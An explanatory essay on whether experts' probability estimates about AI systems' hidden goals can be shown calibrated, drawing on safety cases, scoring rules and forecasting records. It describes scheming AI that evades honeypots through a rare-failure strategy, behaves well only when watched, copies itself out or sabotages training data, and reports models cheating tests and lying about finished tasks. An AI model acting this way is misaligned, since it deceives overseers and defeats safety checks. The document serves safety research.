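# Can experts be shown to be calibrated about the goals of AI systems?

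## Calibration, safety cases and questions about AI goals

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person gives to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, over the years, it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. Calibration matters for AI because developers have begun to defend their decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes such cases as an "aspirational north star" for the company's own training runs.

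Some safety cases depend on the answer to a goal question, meaning a question about what an AI system is disposed to pursue, such as whether it would act against its developers if it could get away with it. No instrument measures this, so someone who knows the system has to estimate the answer, and whoever relies on the safety case has to decide how much to trust that estimate.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

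A miscalibrated forecaster is overconfident if only 70% of the claims she rated at 80% prove true, and underconfident if 95% of them do. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know almost nothing. Somebody who knows only that half of all claims of a certain kind prove true can say 50% every time and be calibrated. This person lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

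The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and its outcome, counted as 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. Lower scores are better, 0 is perfect, and stating 50% every time gives 0.25. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that forecasters worsen their expected score if they state anything other than their best estimate.

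Suppose Ada and Ben judge the same ten claims, five of which turn out to be true. Ada gives each claim a 50% chance of being true. Ben studies the claims and gives five of them a 95% chance and the other five a 5% chance. Four of the claims he gave 95% turn out to be true, as does one of the claims he gave 5%.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities stated | 50% for all ten | 95% for five, 5% for five |
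| Share that proved true | 50% | 80% of the "95%" claims, 20% of the "5%" claims |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

Ben's score comes from eight small misses of 0.05 and two large ones of 0.95. The middle rows follow a formula that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) recommend in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*: Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. If Ben had stated the frequencies that actually occurred, 80% and 20%, instead of 95% and 5%, his score would have been 0.16. His miscalibration, in this case overconfidence, therefore added 0.0225 to his score. His discrimination is the difference between 0.16 and the 0.25 he would have scored by always stating the average rate. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for everyone. Ada's score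 equals this term. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) gives that as the expected result for a forecast that is reliable but has no discrimination.

Ben wins, and for most purposes he should, since his answers carry information and Ada's carry none. For a safety decision, though, look at what his 5% means. Claims that he rates at 5% come true 20% of the time, four times as often as he says. A company willing to accept a 5% risk but not a 20% risk would go wrong by trusting him. Even if Ben had claimed complete certainty, with 100% and 0% in place of 95% and 5%, his Brier score would have been 0.20, still better than Ada's. So a good Brier score is weak evidence that someone's small probabilities are as small as they look. (Ten outcomes are far too few to establish any of this about a real person. The numbers only show how the measures work.)

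Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, not of a single one. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) illustrates this with an example: if a person gives a claim a probability of .7 and it proves false, that does not invalidate the judgement, but if a person gives .7 to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 prove true, something is wrong. Strictly, then, calling an expert's 2% "calibrated" is shorthand for a statement about the expert's other judgements, together with an assumption that the 2% belongs among them. If an expert has judged the goals of only one AI system, anyone who calls that judgement calibrated has to place it in a larger set, such as judgements about other AI systems, technology forecasts or answers to general-knowledge questions, and defend the choice. Calibration on one kind of question may not transfer to another.

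### The alignment claim and its legs

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, identify four parts of a safety case: the objective the system must meet, the arguments that it meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the system is initially assumed to be unsafe. The objective can be strict. In one of their examples, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people.

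A developer can try to meet an objective by arguing that the system is incapable of serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is aligned. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the alignment claim as the claim that a system will not, of its own accord, act in ways that could lead to egregious harm, even though it could. This claim raises questions about the system's goals, and it is also the hardest to support. According to *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), citing the International AI Safety Report, the field is least equipped to argue that a system will behave properly even when nothing constrains it. Developers still have a reason to want the alignment claim, because they can no longer argue that systems are incapable of serious harm once those systems become capable enough to cause it.

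Developers can support the alignment claim with several lines of argument, or legs, each with its own evidence. Three legs come up repeatedly.

Behavioural tests are the most direct. The developer places the system in honeypots, staged situations that look like a real chance to do something forbidden, such as tampering with its own training data, and records what it does. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) addresses the danger of scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. According to the paper, good conduct in honeypots is strong evidence only if the honeypots resemble the situations the system will meet in use and the system is not declining them merely to look good.

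A second body of evidence comes from inside the model. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an output) and look for patterns that go with an intention to deceive. They would validate the probe on models that other researchers had deliberately made to scheme. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues judged that arguments of this type mostly still lacked that validation.

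Evidence can also come from how the developer trained the model. Researchers guess which properties of training might produce scheming, test in small experiments whether they produce warning signs, and then train the real model without those properties. Buhl and colleagues' debate sketch is more theoretical. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy, so a system that has learned to play well should be mostly honest. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

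They do suggest that several independent arguments could add up to a decent safety case even if each has flaws. This depends heavily on the arguments being independent. Suppose researchers use the same artificially scheming models both to validate their probes and to find out which training properties are dangerous. If those models poorly represent a system that came to scheme by accident, both arguments weaken at once, and the safety case is much weaker than one would expect from the number of arguments.

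### Where the expert's probability enters

Balesni and colleagues split the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it schemes)

Tests can provide a fair amount of evidence about the last factor. In a hypothetical case from Balesni and colleagues, an AI agent prepares training data for other models and might poison it. A red team plays the attacker. The automated monitor misses 1% of the attacks, human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags, and half of the attacks that get past both fail anyway because the agent makes mistakes. The attacks therefore succeed about 0.75% of the time. These figures are invented, but a developer could measure real ones by running attacks and counting the results.

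The middle factor, which concerns the system's goals, can't be estimated by counting. The developer has only indirect evidence, such as honeypot tests in which the system didn't misbehave, a probe that flagged nothing, and a training process without known warning signs. Someone has to judge how far each result bears on what the system would do in untested conditions. The same holds for safety cases generally. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) locates the problem at the lowest claims in the argument, which rest directly on evidence, and where a numerical confidence will often depend on experts' subjective judgement. Balesni and colleagues think that current methods of reaching numerical probabilities would very likely be miscalibrated, and they use their formula only to organise the reasoning.

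A calculation shows how much this judgement can matter. Suppose a system has declined all of 1,000 honeypots. Before the test, an expert put the chance that it had a hidden harmful goal at 10%, and she assumes that a harmless system would certainly pass. If she thinks a system with such a goal would pass only 1% of the time, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) lowers her estimate to about 0.1%. If she thinks it would pass 90% of the time, her estimate falls only to about 9%. The test record is the same in both cases, so the eightyfold difference comes entirely from her opinion of how a system with a hidden goal behaves under test.

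The 90% figure is plausible. Balesni and colleagues describe a "rare failure" strategy in which a scheming system acts on good opportunities with a probability of, say, 1 in 10,000. Such a system would have about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 honeypots without acting on any of them. Over a million comparable opportunities in real use, it would act about 100 times.

### Why goal questions lack feedback

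Lichtenstein and colleagues draw a calibration curve by first collecting many probabilities on items whose correct answers the experimenters know or will soon know. This step tends to fail for questions about AI systems' goals, for four reasons that have different remedies.

Sometimes the evidence that would test an expert's judgment comes late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. An expert who had vouched for the model beforehand would have received feedback, but only after the decision it was needed for. Patience and good records help with the delay, but the feedback is also lopsided. A flagrant enough act can show that a system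 had a bad disposition, while no amount of good conduct proves that it lacks one, and the developer may well replace the model before it has a long record. Common practice adds to the problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases for seldom treating the case as something to maintain throughout a system's life, as other safety-critical industries do. Late evidence is of little use for checking calibration if nobody compares it with the expert's original probabilities.

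Other answers would come only through serious harm. The scenarios that Balesni and colleagues list include an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, corrupting its successor's training data, or sabotaging military infrastructure. Nobody is going to release fifty doubtful systems to see how many do such things. Ordinary caution also prevents some outcomes from being observed. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That may well have been the right decision, but nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it had been released then. Where developers withhold the systems that worry experts most, the experts' high probabilities go unscored, and the record consists mostly of low probabilities about systems that already looked fine.

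A false answer is worse than a missing one. A system may behave well because it recognises the test. OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track whether models notice that they are being tested and set thresholds for blocking, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni and colleagues point out that a system that cannot spot a honeypot might still decline it, because it could believe the opportunity is real but judge the risk of getting caught too high. In either case, the evaluators would record "no harmful goal". The expert who put the chance of one at 2% would get the credit and the expert who said 60% would look like an alarmist, even though the second may have been nearer the truth. Collecting more outcomes of this kind would not make the experts' scores more accurate.

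The last reason is that people disagree about what a goal is in an AI system and which behaviour shows one, and a complete record of the system's behaviour wouldn't settle this. Balesni and colleagues count a system as scheming if it covertly pursues misaligned goals at any point in its life, including goals it picks up during a single task in deployment. They note that earlier authors, including Hubinger and Carlsmith, used the idea more narrowly, for a strategy that a system follows during training. A system that was honest in training but became deceptive during a later task would be a schemer only on the broad definition. Two experts could therefore agree on everything the system did and still score the same forecast differently. Buhl and colleagues, writing about debate, call scheming "hard to conceptualise and formalise", and their proposal is partly an attempt to do without the concept.

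### What can be turned into a checkable prediction

A good deal of a goal question does break down into predictions that somebody can score within days or months:

- In how many of the next 1,000 honeypots will the model take the forbidden route?
- Will monitoring turn up a confirmed case of the model disabling a safeguard in its first 90 days of internal use?
- If the developer retrains the model without some suspect property of the training process, will the warning signs become rarer?
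- If one team deliberately trains a hidden disposition into a model (a planted goal), will another team identify it?

Each of these has an agreed answer, or can have one if the experts decide in advance what counts. Forecasts about average behaviour are the easiest to score. Buhl and colleagues draw on a distinction between low-stakes alignment, where a few bad actions cannot cause egregious harm, and high-stakes alignment, where a few worst-case actions can. In a low-stakes setting, what matters is the share of bad outputs, which a developer can estimate from a sample provided that people can recognise a bad output. In a high-stakes setting, a sample can have an excellent average without including the one action that matters.

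This conversion leaves open what the system would do in a situation that it takes to be real, with a good chance of success and little risk of discovery. The predictions in the list bear on that question, and an expert who does well on them has shown some skill at predicting how AI systems behave, but she may be predicting only how they behave when people are watching. We can count her record in favour of her answer to the open question only if we believe that her skill carries over to situations where the system thinks it is unlikely to be caught. A scheming system would exploit this same difference by behaving well only when it thinks it is being watched.

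The first question is whether anyone can demonstrate calibration about AI goals, either directly or by showing that calibration on checkable questions carries over. If nobody can, it becomes pressing to decide how much of a safety case may still rest on an expert's probability that a system has no harmful goals.

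## What it would take to demonstrate calibration

The simplest demonstration would compare a long record of an expert's probabilities about the goals of AI systems with the truth about each system. Suppose for now that someone can find out the truth. An expert examines N models and gives each a 1% chance of having a hidden harmful goal, and none of them has one. How well does her record support the 1%?

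### How many models a small probability needs

If models that she rates at 1% really have harmful goals at some rate p, and the models are independent of one another, the chance that all N turn out clean is (1 − p)^N. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

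For 20 models this bound is about 14%, so the true rate could still be fourteen times the expert's figure. She would need 299 clean models to bring the bound down to 1%. Surgeons face the same problem with a complication that none of their patients has yet suffered. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for more than 30 cases, which is to estimate the bound as roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

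An upper bound is a strict way to read a record, so it helps to also compare how likely 20 clean models would be at different true rates. The probability is 82% if the true rate is 1%, 36% if it is 5%, and 12% if it is 10%. The record is therefore some evidence for 1% over 10%, but very little for 1% over 5%. A single harmful goal among the 20 would raise the bound to about 22%, and the expert would then need to examine 473 models in all, without finding a second harmful goal, to lower it to 1%.

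Real models are also less independent than the formula assumes. Developers build successive versions from similar data with similar methods, so one flaw in the method could give all of them the same goal. If the 20 models belong to four families, and every model in a family shares the same answer, the expert effectively has four observations and the bound is 53%.

A Bayesian might object that this calculation ignores what the expert already knew. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including such knowledge in the prior, the analyst's starting probability distribution over possible rates. Priors meant to express ignorance can produce conflicting estimates when no event has yet occurred. After 20 clean models, a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives the next model a 4.5% chance of having a harmful goal. The Jeffreys prior, another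 standard choice, gives 2.4%. An informative prior would avoid this conflict, but for AI goals it would have to rest on someone's opinion about how often training produces harmful ones. With only 20 observations, that opinion would strongly influence the result, and its calibration is as uncertain as that of the 1% estimate it is supposed to support.

So far the truth about each model has come free. In practice an audit has to supply it, and audits can miss things. Let d be the share of real harmful goals that the audits find. The chance that a given model produces a confirmed find is then p × d, and a clean record limits only this product. To get the bound on p, we divide by d:

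| Models audited, nothing found | Upper bound if audits find every harmful goal | Upper bound if audits find half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 1% |

If the audits find only a tenth of such goals, 20 clean audits can't rule out that every model has a harmful goal. Even if all 20 models had one, there would be a 12% chance that the auditors found none. And if nobody knows the detection rate for concealed goals, no number of clean audits can put an upper limit on how common harmful goals are, because the detection rate might be zero.

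Researchers can measure how often auditors find planted goals. The result applies to other goals that are about equally hard to find. A goal that arose by accident, in a system that recognises audits, may be much harder to find. To measure the detection rate for such goals, researchers would need a collection of known examples, and they could then score the experts on those examples directly.

An expert usually forms her opinion from the same honeypots and probes that the auditors use. If these share a blind spot, she and the auditors will make the same mistakes, and her score will look excellent despite them.

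### What has to be alike for calibration to carry over

Since no expert has a record of 299 independent models with known goals, anyone who defends her 1% will probably point to her record on other questions. Cooke's method similarly weights experts by their scores on questions with known answers, which assumes that the scored and unscored questions are alike in whatever drives an expert's errors. Statisticians express this assumption as exchangeability. The questions are exchangeable to someone assessing the expert if shuffling the labels "scored" and "unscored" among them would not change what he expects about her errors.

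Whether we can use an expert's record on past questions to judge her forecast on a new one depends on how we classify the new question, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. For example, a forecast of whether a certain model would sabotage its successor's training is a technology forecast, a judgement about concealed intentions, and a claim with a low stated probability. It also differs from a weather forecast because the model may be trying to mislead the expert. An expert may be calibrated on some of these sets of questions and badly calibrated on others, and we can't tell from her record which set is relevant.

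Changing only the difficulty of the questions can turn a person's overconfidence into underconfidence. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, discuss experiments in which people choose the likelier of two answers and state how sure they are. People tend to be overconfident on hard sets, where they get about 60% right, and underconfident on easy sets, where they get about 80% right. A plausible explanation is that they expect to get about 70% right and adjust too little for the difficulty of the set. Raising a person's probabilities to correct her underconfidence on easy questions would then make her overconfidence on hard questions worse. Nobody knows what share of questions about AI systems' goals experts get right, so we can't tell from their record on other questions whether their probabilities should be raised or lowered.

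Kadane and Fischhoff also prove that a simple correction rule can't work in general. Suppose events to which an expert gives 20% happen 30% of the time, so we read all her 20%s as 30%. She then gives 20% to each of five possibilities, exactly one of which will come true. Our corrected figures add up to 150%. According to the proof, if both her numbers and the corrected ones must obey the laws of probability, a rule that depends only on the stated number has to leave every number unchanged.

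A correction that depends on the subject escapes this result. If a forecaster predicts rain too often, we can lower his 80% for rain to 70% and raise his 20% for a dry day to 30%. The equivalent for AI would be a correction for experts who give harmful goals too low a probability. To work out its size, we would need outcomes about harmful goals. (Kadane and Fischhoff add that people's stated numbers often aren't coherent probabilities in the first place, and shift with details such as whether the form asks for percentages or odds. Recalibration may then be possible, but only if the conditions match those of the original study.)

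### Why an expert's own confidence is no evidence

Without a suitable record, an expert might offer an assurance that she has thought hard about her uncertainty and that when she says 1% she means 1%. This assurance has no value as evidence of calibration, because *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that any coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must expect to be well calibrated if she learns the outcome of each forecast before making the next one.

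More exactly, suppose someone picks test days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows before each day's outcome. If the number of test days grows without limit, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that the share of those days on which the event happens will approach his average forecast for those days. When he gives rain a 30% chance, he expects the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) to average 0.3, given everything he knows, so he expects the difference between outcome and forecast to average zero. These differences add up like winnings from a series of fair bets, and Dawid shows that their average shrinks to zero as the series grows.

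Dawid illustrates the awkward consequence with temperatures in Denver. Each day a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. Suppose the maximum exceeds it on 80 of the first 100 days. By his own probabilities, this is as unlikely as getting 80 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, a chance of less than one in a billion. Most people would conclude that he has been guessing too low. But if he is strictly coherent, he has to treat the result as a fluke and still believe that the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding the temperature he named.

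A coherent forecaster with a terrible record is therefore as sure of his future calibration as one with an excellent record, so their confidence can't help us tell them apart. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes a perfectly coherent person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) proves that a forecasting system is calibrated only on sequences of data that are rare in a topological sense, although Bayesian forecasters are certain of their calibration.

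The theorem requires that the rule for selecting the test set not depend on the outcomes. Otherwise, as Dawid notes, somebody could select only the days on which the event did not happen, and the observed share would be zero whatever the forecaster said. This condition matters a good deal for records about AI goals. Whether a question about a hidden goal is ever settled depends partly on its answer, because a clumsy schemer is more likely to be caught than a skilful one.

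The theorem also assumes regular feedback, which goal questions seldom provide. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), without such feedback a coherent person expects to be well calibrated on a set of exchangeable events only if she regards them as independent. An expert on AI goals has little reason to do so, because all her judgements may rest on one theory of how training shapes goals.

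Suppose an expert is 90% sure of a theory on which 1% of systems have harmful goals, and thinks the figure is 41% if the theory is wrong. Her probability for any one system is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. That figure is honest and coherent, but she already knows that over many systems the share with harmful goals will be near 1% or 41%, not 5%. The abstract of *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* gives a related result: someone who is unsure of her own calibration will never regard any two events as independent.

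Dawid left open whether a coherent forecasting method could correct itself by monitoring its own record. Oakes (1985) showed that none can. Dawid advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities as they would a computer program for medical diagnosis, trusting them tentatively and changing them when they conflict with reality, even though such changes are incoherent.

One can fairly reply that real experts are not coherent Bayesians. Kadane makes a version of this reply, pointing out that nobody could write down in advance how they would respond to every future discovery. Real people who feel well calibrated may tend to be so, but that is an empirical claim, and testing it on questions about AI systems' goals would again require such questions with known answers.

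### The argument in "Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think"

The UK AI Security Institute has examined the same difficulty in a plan to let AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, with each generation of agents helping to establish that the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that each round should end in an overall safety assessment, which they define as a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The assessment could be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. Their argument also matters for human experts, because they expect the underlying errors whether people or AI agents make the judgement.

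Nobody can safely observe what agents do when serious harm is possible, so researchers study proxies, such as honesty evaluations and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. They then have to judge how much each proxy reveals about the agent. Bowkis and colleagues classify this judgement as a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning a task with no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

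One way around the problem is to practise on an easier task. If we want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, we might train it to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, which we can score, and hope that the skill generalises. But these scores only reflect how well the agent predicts models' behaviour inside the evaluations. If the evaluations measure honesty poorly, an agent could predict their results perfectly and still know little about honesty. The same applies to a human expert with a good record of predicting honeypot results.

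Researchers again face the problem of shared weaknesses when they combine the evidence. In an example from the paper, ten research papers each support the claim that the next agent is not scheming, but all of them assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. With invented numbers, if the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds, ten independent papers reduce it to about 0.1%. But if there remains a 10% chance that the shared theory is false and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%. Treating the papers as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of about fifty, even if each paper were sound within its stated uncertainty.

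Other sciences recover from errors of judgement because later experiments reveal them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this process, since an over-optimistic assessment may lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake.

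The argument gives good reason to think that nobody can check an expert's calibration about scheming in the ordinary way, but much less reason to think that experts are miscalibrated. Someone who has predicted hundreds of evaluation results may have learned something about how training shapes models, and Bowkis and colleagues themselves count generalisation from easier tasks among the leading approaches. Even so, someone who relies on a safety case needs grounds for trusting the expert, and unverified skill doesn't provide them.

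A flawed evaluation can still support a sound conclusion if we know its error rate, so the argument that a proxy task is no better than the evaluation behind it also needs a qualification. Audits that find half of all harmful goals gave a weak but valid bound of 28% for 20 models. The argument is decisive when the error rate is unknown or when the expert and the evaluation are wrong on the same cases, and both are likely for concealed goals.

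The lack of safe feedback is also only partial. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Experts can already build a record on such cases. But they can't yet learn from them how well they would judge a system that conceals its intentions competently, and Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about systems much more capable than today's.

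The paper's empirical evidence is weaker than its reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work on hard tasks, but not how many errors go undetected, because they include only cases the developers detected.

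Bowkis and colleagues propose two main kinds of remedy. Researchers could study generalisation, in theory and by experiment, until they can predict when skill on an easy task will carry over to a hard one. Or they could improve people's ability to judge the hard task by breaking it into easier parts, for example through debates between AI systems. Some of those parts will still need judgement, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods for breaking tasks down can't properly recombine probabilities whose errors are correlated. They suggest that Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which others, might help.

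Most of the research they suggest needs hard questions with known answers, and they name two sources. The first is questions that are easy for specialists but hard for everyone else, so that specialists can supply the answers while others make the judgements. The second is completed research projects, whose results can be used to test AI agents that finished training before those results came out. One could score human experts in a similar way, on experiments whose results they haven't seen.

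Another suggestion is for a red team to have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while a blue team tries to find them. This may be the most useful test on the list for showing calibration about goals, because it includes an opponent who wants the judge to be wrong, which few ordinary forecasting questions have. It still only partly resembles judging an AI's own goals, because people choose what the agent hides and when.

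### Scoring experts against one another

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 methods from economics and psychology for scoring answers when nobody knows the truth. Ordinary scoring breaks down when the outcome is a disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a manager asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt and promises to pay for accuracy after the quarter ends. The firm could not pay if it went bankrupt, so the adviser does best to answer zero whatever she believes. An expert whose reward depends on the world surviving a dangerous AI system has the same incentive to report no risk.

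The simplest alternative is to pay people for giving the same answer as someone else, but this encourages them to guess the common opinion and keep any special knowledge to themselves. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx will just write "lynx", since the other player probably wouldn't know the species.

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, is more refined. It uses each person's report to predict another person's report, and pays according to how good the prediction is. If all respondents start from the same beliefs and each then receives a noisy signal of the truth, honest reporting is an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying while the others are honest. Unfortunately, there are also dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which players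 repeated a simple version of the game and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. People on a flat fee were more truthful. (The game made collusion easy and honesty cost no effort, so the comparison somewhat favours the flat fee.)

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that doesn't reward people for following the consensus. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. The method rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts say that a model has a hidden goal and the group predicted 15%, those who said yes score well despite being in the minority. Answering honestly raises a respondent's expected score because people who hold an opinion tend to take it as a sign that others hold it too, and so expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is.

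Some evidence suggests that the method makes people more honest. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, in a list where a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items. In another of their experiments, recounted by Lehmann, people with real money at stake gave away 44% of their earnings, while people who answered hypothetically said they would give 77%. A third group, told that truthful answers would maximise their reward, gave a figure of 47%. Lehmann points out that most such studies give respondents only this assurance and don't explain the method, so the results are mainly evidence for the effect of the assurance.

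In all these cases the respondents knew the truth, or could easily have found it by consulting their own minds, and the problem was to get them to report it. An AI expert may be honest and still be wrong. Suppose a system has a hidden goal that leaves no trace in the evidence, and 95% of experts say it has no hidden goal, when the group predicted that 90% would. The truth serum rewards the 95% and penalises the few who are right. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a later version of the idea, which treats an answer that is more common than predicted as more likely to be true. This can correct a mistaken majority if a minority has better information and knows that the others lack it, but no expert has better information about a goal that leaves no trace.

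Reciprocal scoring comes closest to what a safety case needs, because it yields numerical forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides skilled forecasters into separate teams and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and judge well, the best strategy is to do the same. Reciprocal scoring has bad equilibria too. For example, three forecasters who all answer "zero" without thinking would match one another. Karger and colleagues argue that these equilibria disappear if the participants know that at least one of them always makes a serious effort and believe that serious effort leads to the same answer.

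In their main experiment, 1,284 people forecast things like the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. The researchers told one group that they would score its forecasts against the real outcomes. They told another that they would use reciprocal scoring, which compared its forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The median score on the main measure of error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes.

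That is a good result for the method, but the accuracy came from a panel that participants could sensibly treat as a stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters on it had earned their reputation on questions with known answers, and in the experiment they too were competing to match the real outcomes. No panel has a comparable record on AI goals. A second study is closer to the AI case. Two teams of a dozen forecasters estimated the effects of 13 COVID-19 policies, and their estimates were fairly similar, but the similarity is hard to interpret because nobody could observe what each policy would have done.

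The mathematics of the method shows what it leaves out. Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster receives a signal equal to the truth plus independent noise that averages zero. Suppose instead that all the signals also contain a shared error b:

signal = truth + b + individual noise

If the noise has variance σ², the average of n signals has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. More forecasters reduce the second term, and bigger prizes may too by encouraging more work, but neither affects b. Suppose 20% of some class of AI systems have harmful goals, but misleading evidence leads 100 experts to give estimates clustered around 2%. Their average will be very stable but wrong by 18 percentage points. Each of them will still score well, and an expert who said 20% would get the worst score in the group.

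So agreement under these rules can show that experts took the question seriously and read the evidence in similar ways, but not that they are calibrated. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range risks, to supplement objective scores where those are unavailable. Lehmann, considering the field as a whole, doesn't yet recommend using these methods in science, policy or business, because the evidence for them is sparse and weak and respondents find most of them hard to understand.

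Lehmann mentions a more promising possibility. Scoring forecasts against the truth still encourages honesty when each forecast has only a small chance of being checked. For example, someone who wants honest forecasts about whether ten studies will replicate can promise to repeat one of them, chosen at random. An AI developer could try something similar by storing its retired models with the experts' original probabilities and promising to audit a random sample when better tools exist. Random selection would keep the choice of cases from depending on the answers. The developer would still need to know what share of hidden goals the better tools miss.

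## Track records of forecasters and professionals

Political analysts, weather forecasters and doctors can have long records of stated probabilities with known outcomes, which experts on AI goals lack. If calibration carries over from one kind of question to another, people with such records should stay calibrated when the subject, time span or difficulty changes, but if it is specific to a subject, they should be calibrated on only some subjects.

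### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He followed 284 experts. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 28,000 forecasts. Both counts are probably right, since a forecast usually covered three possible outcomes and the expert gave a probability for each.

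Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes a typical question, which asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the three answers. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience. Tetlock scored their calibration and discrimination separately.

On average, the experts barely beat someone who gave each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance. They clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but simple rules that extended the recent past into the future did better than the experts, and statistical models did much better. Tetlock said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that when the experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of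 the time.

The experts were also no more accurate in their own fields than outside them, and those with long experience did no better than the rest. Specialist knowledge therefore added little to accuracy. If anything, the equal accuracy suggests that the experts could use whatever skill they had outside their fields too. The finding doesn't show that calibration is specific to a domain. For that, Tetlock would have needed people whose probabilities were reliable on one subject and unreliable on another.

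*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that Tetlock's experts were more than 20 percentage points overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own fields, but only about 3 points overconfident about short-term outcomes outside them. This gap may reflect a difference between domains, but the time span also differs, so we can't tell which mattered. If the field did matter, forecasting in their own field made the experts more overconfident.

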